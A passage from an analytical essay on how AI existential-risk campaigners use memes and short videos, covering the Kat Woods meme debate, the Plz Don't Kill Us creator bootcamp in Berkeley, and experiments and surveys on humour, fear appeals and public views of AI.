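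By this account, the title had some basis but emphasized a detail. Anyone who saw only the title would have pictured a killing, but the source was a chatbot test in which nobody was harmed. People who clicked saw the same video as before, so if it explained the experiment properly, far more people heard the explanation. Spartz's story is weaker as evidence that the word made the difference, because it concerns one video, which might have become popular later for other reasons, and Spartz has a method to recommend.

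### Would bad memes discredit the cause?

Kat Woods, a co-founder of the AI safety organisation Nonlinear, posts so many memes about AI risk on Reddit that the LessWrong user just_browsing wrote a complaint titled "Everywhere I Look, I See Kat Woods". The post called her content "engagement bait" and said it seemed designed to convince readers instead of making them smarter. It compared the memes to those of the animal rights group PETA, which many people find embarrassing. The user had become vegan because of the essayist Brian Tomasik and videos of male chicks being ground up, not because of PETA.

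This example doesn't quite support the complaint, because footage of chicks in a grinder appeals to emotion at least as strongly as any meme does. In later comments, just_browsing conceded that the facts behind Woods's memes were usually right, and that they would have written a post praising her if the memes had been funnier. The more serious criticism concerned one meme, which implied that every objection to existential risk is easy to debunk and that only a stupid person could remain unconvinced. The meme gave no sign that thoughtful people who have studied these questions at length often find them hard and uncertain.

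Another user, seed, replied that the memes were funny. LessWrong members try to explain rather than persuade, but seed saw no reason to enforce that custom on Reddit, where the aim is to prevent unsafe AI rather than to train better thinkers. It is legitimate for feelings to move people to act, and they become a problem only when someone uses them to push beliefs away from the facts.

Seed also argued that PETA gets results, and quoted a long list of victories from PETA's website. But PETA won these through negotiations, undercover investigations, lawsuits and, in the case of McDonald's, more than 400 demonstrations, not through memes. The list suggests that a group can succeed even if many people find it annoying, which gives Woods some support, but it doesn't show whether being annoying helped.

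Upvotes don't settle the matter either. Woods's posts often scored well, but just_browsing pointed out that people who dislike this sort of content leave the forums where it appears, so the votes come from those who remain. Seed thought the critic should have run a survey. Both of them already believed that AI safety was a pressing problem, so their disagreement is good evidence of what annoys or amuses committed insiders. A stranger who sees the same meme in a social media feed could react in ways neither would predict.

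A meme-maker could gain views while damaging the reputation of the wider movement. In an earlier note on movements and their reputations, just_browsing quoted the political analyst David Shor, who argued that activists gain attention, careers and funding by putting a controversial demand in its least favourable light, while the moderates on their side suffer for it. But one LessWrong commenter observed that people in AI safety earn respect and money by worrying about what might look bad, which would lead them to overestimate the danger of a silly meme.

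The debate about protests is similar. In a discussion of *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy*, one participant feared that hearing of the risk first from "those crazy fringe protestors" would seriously harm later attempts to persuade people. Someone replied that this was a strong conclusion. Participants also brought up climate activism, which has had some failures but has persuaded much of the public that the threat is serious.

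Woods and Spartz, who both support attention-grabbing content, have worked together, so their opinions are not fully independent. In April 2023, Woods, who posts on LessWrong as KatWoods, announced a funding network for AI safety projects with Emerson and Drew Spartz.

### Reach against sound reasoning

Ronny Fernandez, who founded Plz Don't Kill Us, a bootcamp for makers of short videos, with the writer Aella, has thought hard about the damage his own side could do. In *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk* (2026), he describes people like himself as promoters of a moral panic. He is confident that the fear is justified, but the people who campaigned against Dungeons & Dragons in the 1980s were also confident in their fears. He therefore tries to follow rules that he would want people on the wrong side of history to follow.

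Fernandez imagines scoring every video on two scales. One is reach, which he measures by how much the video adds to the political will to act on the race to build powerful AI, not by views alone. The other is how sound the reasoning is, or how well it leaves viewers thinking. The best possible videos form a frontier, where doing better on one scale means doing worse on the other. He argues that nobody should want a flawless argument that has no audience, or nonsense that has a huge one, so critics should say where on the frontier they would aim instead of simply asking for more rigour. Established YouTube channels such as Robert Miles's occupy the middle, but Fernandez thinks they mostly reach the same sort of audience as LessWrong, largely technically minded men in their late twenties and early thirties.

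He also separates two effects of an attractive presenter. People are more willing to watch an attractive person make an argument, which he mostly accepts because attention is scarce. They are also more likely to believe the argument, which he calls "irredeemably dumb" and wants to avoid exploiting. The same face produces both effects, so a creator cannot easily get the first without the second. Spartz's retitling is an easier case, because a viewer who has clicked can judge the video separately from its title.

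Fernandez rules out deliberate deception, even for a good end, and incitement to violence. He will correct creators who make an honest factual mistake, and eventually renounce them if they keep making mistakes they could easily have checked. He expects most of the danger to come from creators whose view of the technology or of politics is subtly wrong in a way he cannot prove to them. He would judge these creators case by case, leaning towards inclusion.

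Fernandez raises the objection that sceptics tend to judge a cause by the average argument they hear for it, so many mediocre videos could weaken the effect of good ones. His answer is the least satisfying part of the essay. He grants that the objection makes sense, but discounts it as too clever compared with the simple case for telling people about a danger to their lives. The objection is not especially clever, though, and it is close to what just_browsing feared from Woods's memes. It also complicates Fernandez's frontier, because the value of one video would then depend on all the others.

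Over the weekend of 10 April 2026, days before applications for the bootcamp were due to open, someone attacked Altman's home with a Molotov cocktail, and there may have been a second attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and that OpenAI's Chris Lehane was among those who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Fernandez condemned the violence and recognised ideas much like his own in the first attacker. He spent eight hours deciding whether to abandon the bootcamp and try to talk Aella out of it as well, then chose to run it once and see how it went.

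The account had discussed a whole book, so the attack raises harder questions about warning people of extinction than about using short videos. Not all memes about such attacks come from people who fear extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes that some admirers of young men who attack executives have never spent time on LessWrong, and attributes the memes and Instagram comments to legitimate and widespread frustration.

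### A month of videos in Berkeley

The bootcamp ran in July 2026, partly funded by MIRI. Nearly 60 creators lived rent-free at Lighthaven, a Berkeley conference centre that is also a gathering place for the LessWrong community. Each had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that the organisers repeatedly told them they didn't have to mention AI. The organisers wanted creators whose audiences trusted them and whom they could call on later if needed. By contrast, the Frame Fellowship, a similar programme in the Bay Area, required participants to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society.

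Most participants did not go viral. Their most successful video about AI was a TikTok by Avisha NessAiver, already an experienced science communicator, which debunked misinformation about how much water data centres use. It got more than 6 million views and 800,000 likes, while an influential essay by Andy Masley on the same subject had received 452 likes. This is impressive evidence that a short video can bring a factual correction to a large audience, but the correction made AI look less harmful and had nothing to do with extinction. The most viewed video on the bootcamp's own feed was a sketch about two best friends.

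The organisers would probably be prouder of Avalon Warren, who has over 1.3 million followers and had mostly posted about hair, make-up and fashion. During the bootcamp she posted about a security breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One organiser, keltan, hoped the programme would get more views per dollar than advertising would have. The organisers had not finished a full review when Transformer's article appeared, though their website was already inviting applications for the next round.

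The sharpest criticism came from CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored at the bootcamp and has advised MIRI on communication. CJ described the bootcamp as another multi-million-dollar project on a Californian compound and asked whether the public would see it as a psychological operation. One participant, Camden, cheerfully agreed that it met the technical definition of a manufactured grassroots movement. But CJ was more troubled by the message. The organisers avoided arguments about billionaires, which would appeal to the left, and arguments about the family, which would appeal to the right. CJ suspected that without a moral argument they would reach only people who already agreed with them.

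Fernandez said he would encourage videos against taking existential risk seriously if a participant felt that way, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the bootcamp's videos and found none. That absence could arise without censorship. Nearly all the participants the reporter spoke to had applied because of Aella, and Fernandez acknowledged that people tend to agree with organisers they find cool.

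CJ advised the organisers, "You need to be losing control of the narrative", but was "not convinced that they're willing to let go of being right". Fernandez could hardly follow this advice fully, because his rule against misleading people requires somebody to judge what is misleading. But he could let creators choose which harms to talk about and still correct their facts. Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, already makes that choice herself. Her audience is about 70% women, many of them from the African diaspora, and she mostly talks to them about AI and their jobs.

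## What experiments, surveys and audience figures show

Both sides in the argument over Kat Woods's memes were guessing how strangers would react. Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of how memes about AI risk affect what people understand or believe. Most of the most similar experiments test jokes about other subjects, or warnings about AI without jokes.

### Why people can enjoy a joke and ignore it

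Message discounting means treating a funny message as only a joke, and so giving its content less weight. It can happen even when people pay close attention. People who enjoy a joke tend to follow it closely, because getting it takes effort, and they think of fewer objections while doing so. This should make jokes persuasive, but the same people may decide that the speaker was only trying to be funny and not change their minds.

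In 2007, communication researchers had 204 undergraduates each read one of four versions of material drawn from Chris Rock's stand-up, some funnier than others. The students processed the funny and serious versions about equally deeply, but discounted the funny ones more. The funny versions were no more persuasive at first, but they gained influence over the following week. Recall was about 62% for the funny versions and 39% for the serious ones, so students may have remembered the content after forgetting why they had dismissed it.

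Psychologists call this delayed gain a sleeper effect. Kumkale and Albarracín pooled the research on it in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* and found that it requires arguments that make a strong first impression and an equally strong reason to dismiss them. The effect is larger when people are able or motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for dismissing it comes after the message. The shoggoth drawing is a poor candidate for the effect because it contains little argument and immediately looks like a joke. A thread like Helen Toner's, which explains the drawing stage by stage, has a better chance of producing it.

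In experiments on social advertising, humour trivialised the serious message even when the audience didn't find it funny, so a joke that fails may still do harm.

### Memes about climate, allergies and dogs

Climate change is the closest parallel to AI as a subject. Zhang and Pinto (2021), in *Changing the World One Meme at a Time*, found that people who saw climate memes became more willing to take part in online campaigns, partly because the memes aroused empathy, but did not change their view of how risky climate change is. Campaigners might be happy with that result, but it gives no sign that anyone learned anything, and posting about an issue takes fairly little commitment.

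The most careful recent test is a dissertation, Bunquin (2025), *Funny, Felt, Familiar*. Bunquin first analysed 1,025 TikTok videos by science communicators and found that humour, remixed material and borrowed formats were associated with more views, likes, shares and comments. Bunquin then made three videos, each under a minute long, from one script about penicillin allergies. One used stock footage and a voice-over, another showed the scientist speaking, and the third added reaction clips, sound effects and trending music. Each of 610 Americans aged 18 to 25 watched one video.

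Viewers found the meme-heavy video funnier, at 2.6 on a five-point scale against 2.0 for the others, and it left them feeling slightly worse. Their ratings of the risk were almost identical, at 2.5 for the plain video and 2.6 for the other two. The features associated with large audiences on TikTok therefore made little difference to how seriously these viewers took the danger.

Bunquin also reports a small indirect effect, in which the meme-heavy video's humour lowered perceived risk, and suggests that viewers took the message less seriously. This would be evidence of discounting, but the effect's negative sign is probably a mistake. The meme-heavy video increased amusement, and more amused viewers rated the risk higher, so the indirect effect should be positive. Viewers also answered three true-or-false questions about the video's content. This kind of measure is the most needed in the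 debate about AI memes, but the dissertation doesn't report the results.

Memes can change people's judgement of a danger in some circumstances. In *The Effects of Memes on Perceptions and Decision Making*, participants read articles as they would appear in a Facebook feed, some with real memes that supported or contradicted the article. They then answered questions such as whether they would let their dog play with an unleashed pit bull. Memes that contradicted the article had the most influence. If this holds for AI, memes will have the most influence when they contradict the message they respond to, such as a shoggoth meme posted in reply to a company's reassurances or a meme mocking "doomers" underneath a serious news story.

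In *How do you argue with a science denial meme?*, Little and Sulik (2025) tested replies to the anti-evolution question "why are there still monkeys?" They warn that replying with a meme may be counter-productive.

### Jokes and pictures about AI

At least one experiment has used a joke about AI. In October 2020, researchers showed 2,212 Americans a mock tweet from a fictional scientist, "Dr. Jamie Devon", with a cartoon about how hard it is to design AI that allows for human behaviour and error. According to *Humor helps scientists connect with the public and gain trust*, the versions used mild satire, a machine with human traits, both, or no joke. Physics Today's *Humor helps convey science, study suggests* (2025) reports that humour went with a better opinion of science and scientists. But the benefit depended on people being amused, and apart from its effect through amusement, the joke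 lowered opinions of the scientist. The researchers asked how funny the post was, how much people liked the scientist and how credible the material seemed, so the answers don't show whether anyone learned more about AI.

Satire with a target also risks reducing trust in the speaker. In *Examining the Use of Aggressive Satirical Humor on Perceptions of Trustworthiness*, Yeo, Freiling and colleagues (2025) played 723 people an audio clip of a scientist talking about renewable energy. Listeners found both gentle and harsh satire more aggressive than a version without satire, and those who perceived more aggression trusted the scientist less. Woods's meme implying that only a stupid person could doubt existential risk seems likely to have the same problem.

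The shoggoth is a frightening picture as well as a joke. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues tested frightening pictures in a nationally representative US survey. Some respondents saw menacing AIs from films, while others saw virtual assistants, personal robots or no picture. Respondents also read text that presented AI either as social progress or as a Pandora's box. The pictures alone did not affect support for AI, but they changed the effect of the text. The finding fits a meme that both Elon Musk and AI safety researchers could post, and it suggests that the caption matters at least as much as the picture.

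### Serious warnings

People change their minds about AI risk when somebody explains it at length, though the studies are weaker than their headline numbers suggest. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports ten surveys of 50 people each, in the United States and the Netherlands. Depending on the article or video, between 26% and 64% of participants gave a higher estimate of the risk afterwards. The method counted any increase as a success and grouped decreases with no change. Some people will give a slightly higher number the second time whatever they read or watched, so part of the 26% to 64% is probably noise.

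*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared the answers 89 people gave before and after a talk at Harvard. Their average estimate of the risk rose by 6 percentage points. Most people didn't change their estimate, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most, which is encouraging for anyone trying to reach beyond the usual audience. But these newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on the topic, so the result may not apply to people who scroll past a meme.

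Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a larger experiment with 815 Americans. Most read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got wording that made the software sound human ("how they think and make the decisions they do"), and the other half got wording that did not ("the mechanisms behind them"). The wording had little or no effect on their views. This is mildly reassuring about memes that give a language model a face, although reading seven or eight pages of prose is very different from seeing a drawing.

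Another 97 participants read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change, were above 147,000 for the effect on society and about 37 for safety testing. They measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after the reading, which could account for some of that shift.

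The result for losing control of AI, the fear closest to existential risk, was inconclusive. Readers became more pessimistic about AI in general but did not clearly accept the specific claim that worries people who make shoggoth memes. These readers had passed a comprehension test and were paid $16.50, so a meme is unlikely to be more persuasive.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested some critics' objection that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, and found no such effect. Huber, who reported their study for the University of Zurich, writes that people remained aware of present threats even after reading apocalyptic warnings. The finding concerns what audiences think, and doesn't settle whether politicians, journalists and donors, who have limited time and money, neglect one problem for the other.

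### The AI people already have in mind

A meme also competes with the picture of AI its viewers already have. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 1,000 Americans each month to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain their choice. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they collected 11,790 usable answers and sorted them into 20 common metaphors, including AI as a tool, a brain, a thief, a god and a cook combining ingredients. They then used language models to score how human, warm and competent each metaphor made AI sound.

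Most people pictured AI as warm and competent. Over the period, human-likeness scores rose by 34% and warmth scores by 41%. People's metaphors were also related to their attitudes, since those who called AI a thief trusted it less. In the terms of the shoggoth drawing, much of the public saw the smiley face and liked it more every month, while the drawing was reaching its largest audiences. These figures show no sign that the drawing corrected this impression on any scale, though they can't rule out an effect on the minority who saw it.

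Plain definitions seem able to correct some people's picture of AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes tests in which some participants began by defining AI as a sentient, autonomous being. By the end, 21% of participants said their understanding of AI had changed. The two best definitions made people more likely to say that AI detects patterns in data and less likely to talk about consciousness. The same method could be used to test whether the shoggoth meme teaches viewers that a language model begins by predicting text, as described in @anthrupad's labels, or only gives them the impression that something inside the model is alive.

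### Jobs, children and extinction

Perhaps the problem is the subject itself and no format will help. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk less about extinction and more about everyday harms. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now campaign on AI safety. They reason that people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

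These reasons come from research on other topics, and the paper doesn't test them on AI. The paper itself includes a counterexample to the first one, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which helped to mobilise the public by showing a nuclear war. It explains the film's effect by pointing out that viewers in 1983 knew what had happened to Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is reasonable, but it implies that the obstacle is unfamiliarity and that the fear of death matters very little. A good story or image might reduce unfamiliarity.

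Separately from this argument, the paper reports data from October 2025, when 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each screen showed four messages, and people picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children were the most consistent. Messages about existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24, who are also heavy users of short video.

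This is good evidence about which message to choose if there is room for only one, but weaker evidence about whether people would act on it. Nobody in the test signed a petition or rang a politician, and a message can finish last of 18 and still persuade people. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly worded message could greatly affect its score, as when a line about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom saw them as a reason for political action, and many felt that retraining was their own responsibility, so the theme that won the test may not be the one that gets people to act.

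According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Seismic Foundation has also said that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. Yet Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that in various polls around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

Both can be true because a ranking and a rating measure different things. Somebody who is very worried about work, family and extinction still has to rank one of them last. In the foundation's own survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Those figures are almost the same as the one for losing control, and the order appears only when people have to choose. Asking directly about a danger also brings it to mind. Without such a prompt, people in the same survey ranked AI below war, climate change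 and unemployment.

Neither result shows what effect memes had. Worry could have risen because of memes, news about AI companies, films, or using a chatbot at work. To isolate the effect of memes, a pollster would have to compare people who had seen them with similar people who had not, and ideally decide at random who saw them. Worried people also may not know why a language model might be dangerous.

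### What a million views can show

Campaigners usually have audience figures instead. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored on Hank Green's science programme, SciShow, got 1.8 million.

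Most of this enormous gap probably reflects audiences that the creators had built up over years. SciShow would have had plenty of viewers that day whatever the episode was about. For a small organisation, this is still a strong reason to pay an established creator rather than start a channel, if the price is right. That is hard to judge here because the newspaper doesn't report the fee for either video, so the cost per view is unknown. The Future of Life Institute is more open about its total budget. It has funded 30 projects through a programme for digital creators and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. Dividing that spending by views would give a price for reach, but it would count a viewer who left after ten seconds the same as one who watched to the end and looked up the research.

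View counts don't show whether viewers followed a video's argument, believed it or remembered it a week later, and a million views can include many people who already agreed. This limitation applies to the figures for Drew Spartz's retitled video and the most popular clips from the Plz Don't Kill Us bootcamp. A sponsor would learn far more by giving a short quiz to some viewers before the video and to others after it, and the quiz would cost little compared with the video.

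Some people remain unconvinced even after long exposure to the argument. Green made the sponsored episode and has interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on his own channel. He told the newspaper that he takes all these points of view seriously, but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".
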